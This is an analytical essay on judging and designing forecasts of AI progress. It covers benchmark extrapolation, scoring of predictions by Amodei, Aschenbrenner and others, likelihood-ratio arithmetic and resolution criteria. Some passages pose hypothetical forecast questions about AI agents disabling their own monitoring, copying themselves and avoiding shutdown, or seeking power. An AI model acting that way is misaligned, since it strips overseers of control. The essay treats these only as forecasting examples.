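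Scores can't go on doubling past 100%, so a better method is to extrapolate the odds, meaning the ratio of solved problems to unsolved ones. On FrontierMath the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 (odds of 0.02) to 40.7% at the end of 2025 (odds of 0.69), so the odds grew about 34-fold in a year. At the same rate they would grow 14-fold in the next nine months:

0.69 × 14 ≈ 9.7, and 9.7 ÷ (9.7 + 1) ≈ 91%

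A straight line through the percentages would have given 70%. The actual score by September was 94%, so using the odds was much more accurate. But the same calculation starting from o3's 24%, a few weeks later, gives 55%. Someone using this method at the end of 2025 would have had to decide, using something other than the formula, whether o3's jump was part of the trend or a one-off.

Some respondents didn't extrapolate at all. Those whose Cybench forecasts were too low often said only that the benchmark looked hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores in case regulators took an interest. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also did no better than assuming either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat extrapolating the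 trend.

Superforecasters may have been the slowest because of the habit Sempere described of expecting slow change, but they seem to be learning. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did. Assuming that AI will outperform most top professionals at desk work this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is now 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Experts were the more bullish group in the 2022 results, but on this question superforecasters now are.

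Other forecasters have moved their dates further. In November 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers this change and similar ones. Nobody can yet score a revision like this against an outcome, but it does suggest that the earlier date gave too little weight to something, because well-calibrated forecasters should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Forecasters whose revisions nearly all go one way are probably reacting too little to new evidence each time.

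Forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress is fairly recent and may not last. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones in an older survey of AI researchers and found that six had come later than the researchers expected and six earlier. A forecaster who now adds a standard correction for underestimating AI assumes that the last few years are a better guide than the years before them.

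### Where forecasters were too fast

The AI Digest respondents overestimated progress on one benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, where the best score was already 72% when the survey closed. Progress slows near the top because the remaining problems are the hardest or have faulty answers, but many respondents reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. By Epoch AI's count, all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more than that combined total.

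Company leaders have fairly consistently predicted developments too early. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger has marked three of their claims about 2025 as misses: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and one by Dario Amodei about code. Todd's rule may underestimate the delay for claims as broad as Musk's, but an advocate who quotes a chief executive's date should at least double the predicted time.

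The State of AI Report often predicted events that happened later than it said they would. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. This counted as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which also came true too late to count. Other failed predictions identified the right trend but named the wrong company, or depended on mergers that never closed.

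Most of these forecasts depended less on AI improving than on somebody acting by a certain date. For example, a hospital had to stop hiring, or a government had to issue a rule. Revenue is the main exception, because customers had to decide to buy and did so faster than almost anyone expected.

### How selection and grading change a scorecard

AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts and found one correct, a hit rate of 20%, compared with 48% for the State of AI Report. The gap is weak evidence of who understands AI, because the ledger deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and people become known for extreme claims. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, starting with a 1958 claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Its hit rate would therefore be zero however good AI forecasters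 were.

Grading before the deadline biases the results in the opposite direction. If someone forecasts 32% for the end of 2026 and the score reaches 94% in September, a reviewer can record the error immediately, but must wait until the end of December to call a forecast of 99% too high. Todd published his review in October, so some of the forecasts he discusses could only have been shown to be too slow by then. Similarly, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled early only if it happens.

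The AI Digest benchmarks avoid this problem because they all settled on December 31, 2025. The slow bias was much weaker there, with two forecasts clearly too low, one too high and two about right. But those respondents already expected fast progress, so their results don't show how everyone else would have done.

Deadlines also matter on forecasting websites. Nearly 300 people answered Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved as no. A model had passed that level by the following September. If a scorecard records only the answer, someone who expected this in early 2026 would count as no more right than someone who thought it was decades away.

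Graders also have a lot of freedom. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of its partial hits. It graded five of the ten predictions it made in 2025 as partial hits, compared with eight of the 59 it made in all earlier years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on how the forecast is read. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. A scorecard compiled two years later listed three of the essay's main predictions as on track (the abilities of AI models, the growth of computing power and the scale of investment), one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fade; they were three to six months behind the best private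 ones. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay private, he was right and the essay had no clear miss. Grades can also go out of date quickly. The grader gave no credit for revenue, which seemed well short of the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched, but by July, on Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that amount.

People can disagree even about what forecasters said. *Introducing LEAP* announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A commenter who had read the full report argued that the announcement seriously misreported the experts' answers.

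### Which questions deserve confidence

Forecasters can be most confident about minimum scores on benchmarks that are still far from their ceiling. A claim that the best score would be no more than 10 points below the AI Digest median would have come true on all four percentage benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Verified. Four cases are too few to justify 99% confidence, but about 85–90% seems reasonable for such a claim a year ahead. Claims about an exact score or the last few points before 100% warrant much less. Minimum time horizons warrant similar confidence to minimum scores, provided that METR can still measure horizons that long.

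Revenue forecasts also work well as minimums set below the recent trend, with the companies and the accounting measure named. They deserve slightly less confidence than benchmark forecasts because revenue growth depends on customers, and because forecasters now aim higher after earlier forecasts proved too low.

In mathematics, forecasters can safely predict that AI will solve more problems that experts had rated as important beforehand. A forecaster who names a single problem needs a specific reason to put the chance of AI solving it far above 20%.

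Forecasts that total employment won't change much within a year have done well, though a sceptic would make the same forecast. Forecasts that a particular occupation will shrink by a given date have too poor a record to stake much credibility on. The evidence is thinnest for policy forecasts. A forecaster should usually start by assuming that a named law or treaty won't happen within 12 months, and go above 50% only when the people who have to act have already publicly committed to it.

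## Choosing forecasts that separate your view from its rivals

The safest forecasts about AI, such as the prediction that it will solve more open maths problems next year, tend to be ones that almost everybody would make. A forecaster who wants to change minds has to predict events that rivals consider much less likely than the forecaster does, and accept a greater risk of being wrong.

A claim should pass four tests before an advocate stakes much credibility on it. First, rivals should have disagreed with it publicly, preferably by giving a probability. Otherwise they can say afterwards that they expected it too, and they may be right. Some public disagreements are smaller than they sound. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, disagrees, but puts the chance only somewhat below 50%. If "likely"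 means 65% and "somewhat below 50%" means 45%, the event would favour Lifland's group by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

The claim should also follow from the argument that the forecaster wants people to believe. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt believed the forecast had failed but also thought it was a poor question. Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped them up by only 20–40%, even though it was probably writing most of the code they kept. So even if the forecast had come true, people would have learned little about whether AI was about to transform AI research.

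Timing rules out many otherwise good questions. A forecast has to resolve before the decision it is meant to inform, with a few weeks to spare for arguments about the result. If a parliament will vote on a bill in June 2027, a forecast that resolves at the end of that year comes too late for the vote.

Finally, the people the forecaster hopes to persuade have to notice the result. Few ministers follow METR's time horizons. To reach them, the forecaster can choose an event that newspapers will cover anyway, or ask someone the ministers already trust to report how the forecast turned out.

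### How much one forecast can prove

Suppose a warner gives an event an 80% chance and a critic gives it 30%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.30 = 2.67 in the warner's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5 in the critic's favour. A listener should therefore update more if the event doesn't happen, because the warner was surer that it would happen than the critic was that it wouldn't.

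To compare questions before anyone knows the answers, the warner can average these two results. Likelihood ratios multiply, so it's easier to take their logarithms to base 2 and add them up. The unit is then the bit, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a view. If the warner's 80% is correct, the expected evidence for the warner's view is

0.80 × log₂(2.67) + 0.20 × log₂(0.29) = 1.13 − 0.36 = 0.77 bits

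The same calculation works for any pair of probabilities.

| Warner | Critic | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't | Expected evidence if the warner is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 0.29 | 0.77 bits |
| 97% | 90% | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.05 bits |
| 30% | 5% | 6.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 bits |

A forecast to which the warner assigns 97% and a critic assigns 90% provides almost no evidence about whose view is better. The warner would need about 15 such forecasts to provide as much evidence as one where the warner says 80% and the critic says 30%, and a single miss would cancel out about 16 hits. These forecasts may still help show that the warner is well calibrated.

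The forecast at 30% can be worth publishing even though the warner expects it to fail seven times in ten. It offers about 60% as much evidence as the forecast at 80%, and one hit outweighs five misses. But this works only for listeners who look at the probabilities. Someone who counts hits will see an advocate who is usually wrong, so the warner should print the critic's 5% next to the 30% every time the forecast comes up.

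### How much ten forecasts can prove

Ten independent forecasts to which the warner assigns 80% and rivals assign 30% should provide 7.7 bits of evidence. For a listener who started out undecided, that means odds of about 200 to 1, enough to persuade most open-minded people. But the warner should expect two of the ten to miss, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the exact number of misses.

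| Hits out of ten | Chance, if the warner is right | Odds between the two views |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 18,000 to 1 for the warner |
| 9 | 27% | 1,900 to 1 for the warner |
| 8 | 30% | 200 to 1 for the warner |
| 7 | 20% | 22 to 1 for the warner |
| 6 | 9% | 2.4 to 1 for the warner |
| 5 or fewer | 3% | about 4 to 1 or more for the critic |

It's best for an advocate to announce at the start that about two of the forecasts will probably be wrong. Critics will quote the wrong ones anyway, but the advocate can then point to that earlier announcement.

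These figures assume the ten events are independent, but most AI forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. In a simplified example, progress over the next year is either fast or slow. The warner and the critic agree that each event has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. They disagree only about the pace, with the warner giving fast progress an 80% chance and the critic giving it about 13%. Each event therefore still has an 80% chance on the warner's view and a 30% chance on the critic's.

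Eight hits and two misses now favour the warner by only about 6 to 1, instead of 200 to 1. The hits make it almost certain that progress was fast, but the warner considered fast progress only six times as likely as the critic did, so the ratio can't rise above six however many more such forecasts come true. All ten forecasts together provide at most 1.6 bits of expected evidence, about as much as two independent ones.

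An embarrassing record is also much more likely when the forecasts all depend on the same thing. The warner's chance of six or more misses is less than 1% if the ten forecasts are independent, but about 19% if they all depend on the pace of progress, because misjudging the pace would make most of them wrong.

A warner can reduce the problem by choosing events with different causes, though forecasts about companies and governments have a worse record than forecasts about benchmarks. A warner can also make some forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress. For example, a warner might predict that if METR's 80% time horizon passes 24 hours by June 2027, at least one major AI company will report by December that an agent disabled its own monitoring. If the horizon stays shorter, the forecast is void. If the condition is met, the result bears on whether capable AI is dangerous, a claim that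 a critic who also expects fast progress may well dispute.

### Deriving early forecasts from a distant one

Some of the most important forecasts settle too late to be useful, but they often imply that other things will happen first. Greenblatt's post on Anthropic shows how to work these out. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in its AI policy recommendations to the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt doubted this and wanted a way to tell before 2027 who was right.

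He first had to decide what the forecast meant. Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and available in millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Greenblatt turned this into three abilities that outsiders could argue about more easily:

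- AI can do all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as it would progress with human labour.
- In most scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the research work at any given company that people could do remotely.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people could do remotely, with enough computing power to take over perhaps a quarter or more of that work in the US.

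If AI systems obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, he counts the forecast as false. He reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year but, to be charitable, allows the first six. AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The other two could take longer to judge, since a company might keep its best systems to itself and businesses would need time to adapt.

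The forecast also lacked a probability. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post about its recommendations, but the document it submitted said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt settled on interpreting this as about 50%, and noted that a miss would then be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement. If Anthropic meant 25%, a miss would be even weaker evidence.

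To find earlier milestones, he borrowed the timeline of AI 2027, which he read as reaching powerful AI in September 2027. Anthropic's date was about six months earlier, and he judged that real AI was about four months behind the scenario. Meeting Anthropic's date would therefore require 27 months of the scenario's progress in 17 months, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its original length and worked backwards from March 2027.

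| Date | What AI can do, if Anthropic is right | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | (The starting point) | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Usually completes two-week tasks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Does virtually all research engineering | – |
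| February 2027 | Does virtually all AI research and development | – |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | – |

Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time, which is far short of replacing research engineers. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development enough to close the gap. He estimated that even if engineers worked ten times faster, AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because progress depends so much on other things. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 in the table, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast.

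The two views therefore implied noticeably different forecasts for the middle of 2026 and sharply different ones for the end. Greenblatt also wrote that he would raise his estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June, AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually completing tasks that take several weeks. He would still have thought Anthropic's date unlikely. In odds, the rise is from 0.064 to 0.176, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 for the June milestone. That is close to the 2.67 from a hit on a forecast given 80% under one view and 30% under the other.

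Greenblatt had to write both sides of this exercise, which weakens it. He invited corrections, but unless Anthropic adopted the timeline, it could disown any milestone that failed. He also assumed that the company expected fairly smooth progress. If someone instead expected a sudden breakthrough in January 2027, every milestone for 2026 could fail without proving them wrong. Milestones published by Anthropic itself would have been better, but Greenblatt knew of none apart from Amodei's forecasts about code.

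### Where Anthropic and Greenblatt stand now

Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. By May, METR's 80% time horizon was already slightly above the level his trend line projected for the end of the year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an April post about software engineering (SWE), he put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. The previous summer he had moved the other way, writing in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that automation within three years looked about half as likely as it had in January. Revisions in both directions are more reassuring than a steady drift one way, but their size suggests that nobody should rely too heavily on any one of his estimates.

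One of Greenblatt's milestones arrived early and was less significant than he had thought. In the timeline he wrote for Anthropic, AI could usually complete massive software projects by October or November 2026 if the results were easy to check. His example was rewriting the Rust compiler, which turns code written in Rust into a program a computer can run. By the spring of that year, Claude had written a compiler for a different language almost entirely by itself, and in Greenblatt's own tests AI had done what looked like 3–12 months of useful work on each of two large projects. This work was less demanding than his example, but it came half a year sooner.

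He attributes this to AI's ability to write tests for such projects and then keep trying until its work passes them. AI did much worse on tasks that needed judgement about which ideas to pursue. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long. The rivals disagreed about this milestone, but AI could reach it without the research judgement that powerful AI requires. A better milestone would have tested that judgement directly, for example by requiring AI to choose and run research projects that human experts consider worthwhile.

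Claims about speed-ups have a different problem, which is that most of the evidence comes from inside the companies. In the title of another post, included in a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt says he would radically shorten his timelines if the Mythos model had "actually" made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. A real fourfold gain would have beaten the June milestone, so the two sides could disagree about whether the same company was on schedule.

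Anthropic's position has become harder to pin down. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that powerful AI is likely if existing trends continue "for only a year or two longer". That suggests a date between about mid-2027 and mid-2028, and Greenblatt will count the old forecast as false at roughly the start of that period. Amodei may have moved to a later date or may just have been speaking more loosely. In September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the pace of AI development a warning sign that the industry needs to slow down. If companies do slow down, Anthropic could reasonably argue that a late arrival doesn't show its forecast was wrong. Lifland and colleagues avoided this dispute by wording their forecast to rule out such a slowdown.

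Anthropic's original date nevertheless looks much more plausible than it did when Greenblatt gave it 6%. METR estimated in November that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If that lead held at every later stage, powerful AI would arrive around April 2027, a month after the date in Greenblatt's timeline. But the forecast could still easily fail in July. METR's estimate is rough (METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace), and the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland's group expects is a less demanding milestone than powerful AI.

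### Finding questions that divide opponents

Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree mainly about speed, which near-term events can test. The dispute about whether AI will kill everyone is much harder to test. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried two ways of finding short-run questions relevant to it.

For their work on conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability and estimated by how much. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

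The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, or how much a person expects the answer to change their mind. A shocking but almost impossible event scores low, as does a likely event that wouldn't change the person's mind. They express the score as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether AI causes extinction, which is the maximum. These questions scored highest in a comparison with popular questions from two forecasting websites.

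| Question | Settles by | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers must disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The exact multiple is unreliable, because the samples were very small and the superforecasters gave some of their answers in under a minute. But the popular questions scored so badly that an advocate probably shouldn't choose forecasts by browsing a forecasting website. These sites have many questions about how fast AI is advancing,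 but few about harm from AI or whether AI systems do what their developers intend.

Most of the events in the table that would change sceptics' minds are disasters or close to it. The question about shutting people out of ordinary life would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems froze assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. An advocate can't responsibly wait for that before asking for action. The revenue question is the only one of the five about a harmless event, and it may be a better question than it sounds, because revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

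*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's other attempt, which brought the two camps together. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for the questions on which their disagreement depended. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, typically spent 80 hours each on the project, and the worried participants 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Several of those who became less worried gave a reason unrelated to the discussions: politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

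One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Ten independent questions this good, each closing 5% of the remaining gap, would still leave more than half of the original gap.

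Even strong evidence can't bring people together quickly if they start very far apart. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% finds a question that would raise this to 3.4% if the answer were yes. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, higher than the ratio from an event happening that one side put at 80% and the other at 30%. Yet the sceptic would still be far below 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if a single question could settle most of the argument, the two sides would probably have disagreed less in the first place.

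The results are discouraging for anyone who plans to win the argument about extinction with benchmark forecasts. The two groups did not disagree strongly about near-term economic effects or many kinds of progress in AI capabilities. Both thought that AI would probably surpass people at over 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

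The sceptics cared more about demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group's best questions tended to be about AI safety research. An advocate should therefore choose questions that matter to the listener, even if the answers would do little to change the advocate's own mind. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030, so a forecast that convinces one respected sceptic may do more to change minds than a forecast that many newspapers mention briefly.

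Most of these questions run to 2030 or later because they date from 2022 and 2023. McCaslin and colleagues let the experts they interviewed choose their own years, because some expected AI to advance too quickly for the standard dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 to suit them. An advocate in late 2026 could adapt the best questions to settle within months, for example by asking whether a named evaluator will report a particular dangerous ability before the next major policy decision. These shorter-term versions will usually be less informative, since fewer surprising things can happen in a few months.

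### How concern for reputation distorts forecasts

The calculations so far assume that forecasters publish what they believe. Forecasters who care about their reputations may have reasons not to, as the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). In their model, each forecaster combines the consensus with some private evidence to form an honest best estimate. The forecast they then announce depends on how other people give credit.

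Suppose the consensus date for an AI milestone is 2032, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2028, and the two deserve equal weight. The forecaster's honest estimate is then 2030. If the forecaster announces 2030, listeners who assume honesty can work out that the private evidence pointed to 2028, and will later judge the forecaster's skill by how close 2028 was to the actual date. If the forecaster announces 2031 instead, they will conclude that the private evidence pointed to 2030, which is likely to look more impressive once the milestone arrives because 2030 is the forecaster's best guess of the actual date. So the forecaster moves the announced date towards the consensus, even though 2030 was more likely to be right.

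Once listeners expect this, they will correct for it and the trick will stop working. The model predicts that forecasters will then become vague. They might say "around the end of the decade," which reveals only roughly what they know. Advocates who avoid precise dates may have good reasons, but vagueness also protects a reputation for expertise.

The incentive reverses if people notice only the closest forecast, because forecasters then gain by exaggerating how far they differ from everyone else. Most forecasts will cluster near the consensus, so anyone who correctly predicts 2031 or 2032 will share the credit with many others. A forecaster who moves from 2030 to 2029 is slightly less likely to be right, but will share the credit with fewer people if 2029 is correct.

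AI forecasters probably face both pressures. A researcher at a cautious institution has more to lose by standing out, and less to gain, than a little-known blogger. Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were too optimistic and most others' were too slow, which fits the idea that the leaders exaggerated and the others shaded towards the consensus. But they may all have meant what they said, and company leaders also have products to sell, so this is a weak test of the model.

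Choosing questions that separate two views makes exaggeration more tempting, because a hit is stronger evidence when the forecasts are further apart. Suppose a warner believes 60% and the critic has said 30%. Stating 80% raises the likelihood ratio for a hit from 2 to 2.67, but it also doubles the ratio in the critic's favor after a miss. If 60% is correct, the expected evidence for the warner is 0.28 bits from the honest forecast and only 0.13 from the exaggerated one. Someone who makes a single forecast and hopes to get lucky might still choose to exaggerate, but over a long list, exaggerating this much would lose more than half of the evidence expected from honest forecasts.

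Forecasters can protect themselves from both pressures by writing down a probability before looking at anyone else's, then publishing it beside the one they reach after considering other views. Greenblatt's 6%, for instance, partly reflected the opinions of people who expected powerful AI very soon, including Amodei. If he had also published the probability he would have given based only on his own evidence, readers could have seen how much he and Amodei disagreed.

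## Writing down what settles a forecast and what would change your mind

An honest probability is of little use if the forecaster and a critic can disagree afterwards about whether the event happened. A forecaster can prevent most such arguments by writing down the event, the date, the probability, the source of the data, who will judge the result, and what happens if the source disappears.

### A template for resolution criteria

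Consider the claim that "AI will soon be able to work for days without help". It has no date, and people could argue forever about what counts as help. A forecaster could replace it with a claim about METR's 80% time horizon. (The probability here is only an illustration.)

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | METR publishes an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours for any AI model. METR's central estimate counts, not the top of its range. |
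| Date | METR publishes the figure by the end of June 30, 2027, whenever the model itself came out. |
| Probability | 55%, as of December 5, 2026. |
| Data source | METR's public list of time horizons. |
| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result, who has agreed to decide within two weeks. |
| If the source fails | If METR gives only a minimum ("at least 30 hours"), the minimum counts as the estimate. If METR has replaced the measure, the judge uses its replacement. If there is none, the forecast is void but stays on the forecaster's list. |

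*When AI builds itself* shows why the last row matters. It reports that METR found Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could work for "at least" 16 hours, measured at a 50% success rate, and that this was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. That result couldn't have settled a forecast of 20 hours, because the true figure could have been 17 or 30.

AI often becomes too good for a test to measure. If a forecast is void whenever that happens, people who expected fast progress lose credit for some correct forecasts, and people who expected slow progress avoid being marked wrong on some of theirs. It's therefore better to name a second source or choose a threshold well below the most that the test can measure. The example above has this problem because METR may need harder tasks before it can report an 80% horizon of 24 hours. A forecaster who is 75% sure that AI will reach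 that level might therefore give the forecast only 55%.

The forecaster should also tell the judge whether to follow the literal wording or the intended meaning. Following the literal wording is usually safer, because a judge who considers the intended meaning will have to listen to the forecaster's account of it, and by then the forecaster will know the result.

### Whose code, and which lines

Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months had a number and a date, but people still disagree about whether it came true. He made it on March 10, 2025, in answer to a question about jobs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all the code.

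He didn't specify whose code he meant, which lines counted or who would count them. He also gave no probability, although people could check this forecast by September. Earlier in the conversation, he had said he was 70–80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years, a much broader claim that nobody could check soon.

Three days later, Fortune (2025) broadened the forecast to 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption changed what "may" happen in 12 months to what will happen.

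After the six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast as applied to the whole industry. Claude gave it an F, estimating from surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. Greenblatt more charitably took Amodei to mean Anthropic alone. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the forecast, he estimated the company's figures from public statements and private conversations with its staff, and whether they reach 90% depends on what one counts.

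| Whose code | Which lines | Share written by AI, autumn 2025 | Did the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Code that reaches production | 20–25% | No |
| Everyone's | All code | About 40% | No |
| Anthropic's | Lines merged into shared codebases | About 50% | No |
| Anthropic's | All useful code, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Perhaps |
| Some Anthropic teams' | Merged lines | About 90% | Yes |

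None of these figures is a careful measurement, and a chatbot's summary of surveys is particularly weak evidence. But the figures differ so much that better measurements probably wouldn't have settled the argument.

Amodei chose the more favourable readings. In the autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. News articles reported the first answer. In early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said the forecast had come true "at least at some places".

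Individual engineers could report even higher figures. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, as saying that AI had written all his code for over two months. Anthropic published a company-wide figure only later. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged. According to a footnote, the company's leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code, and 80% is a cautious figure, partly because some of the other lines were generated by ordinary software. Greenblatt had guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true 9–15 months after Amodei made it. The 80% figure came after 14 months, so even that guess may have been slightly too early.

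Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of a miss. Greenblatt had expected a miss, and guesses that he would have earned a little over one bit of evidence, meaning he considered a miss slightly more than twice as likely as Amodei did. By that estimate, the miss counts only modestly against Amodei. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted it.

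A better version would have been: "AI will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic's staff merge into its shared codebases during September 2025, according to a count that Anthropic publishes, with its method, by the end of the year." Anthropic would still be reporting the result of its own chief executive's forecast. Greenblatt suggests publishing the number in a system card, the technical document that comes with a new model, because he trusts precise claims there more than remarks in interviews. If a forecaster controls the data, failing to publish it should also count as a miss, since the forecaster could otherwise hide a bad result.

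It also helps to write down what a forecast does not claim. Amodei told Patel that people had taken his March 2025 forecast to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described a series of increasingly strong claims: AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90% of engineers' whole tasks, then all of those, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. One sentence explaining this at the time could have prevented much of the confusion, though it would also have shown listeners how weak a claim he was making.

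### One benchmark, two scores

Even when a forecast names a well-known benchmark and an exact score, people can disagree about whether it came true. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If someone had forecast that "an AI model will score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026", it would be equally reasonable to call the forecast right or wrong, depending on which setup counts.

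The difference comes from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines this as the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two versions, using results for a slightly older model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier in the game, and the software condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

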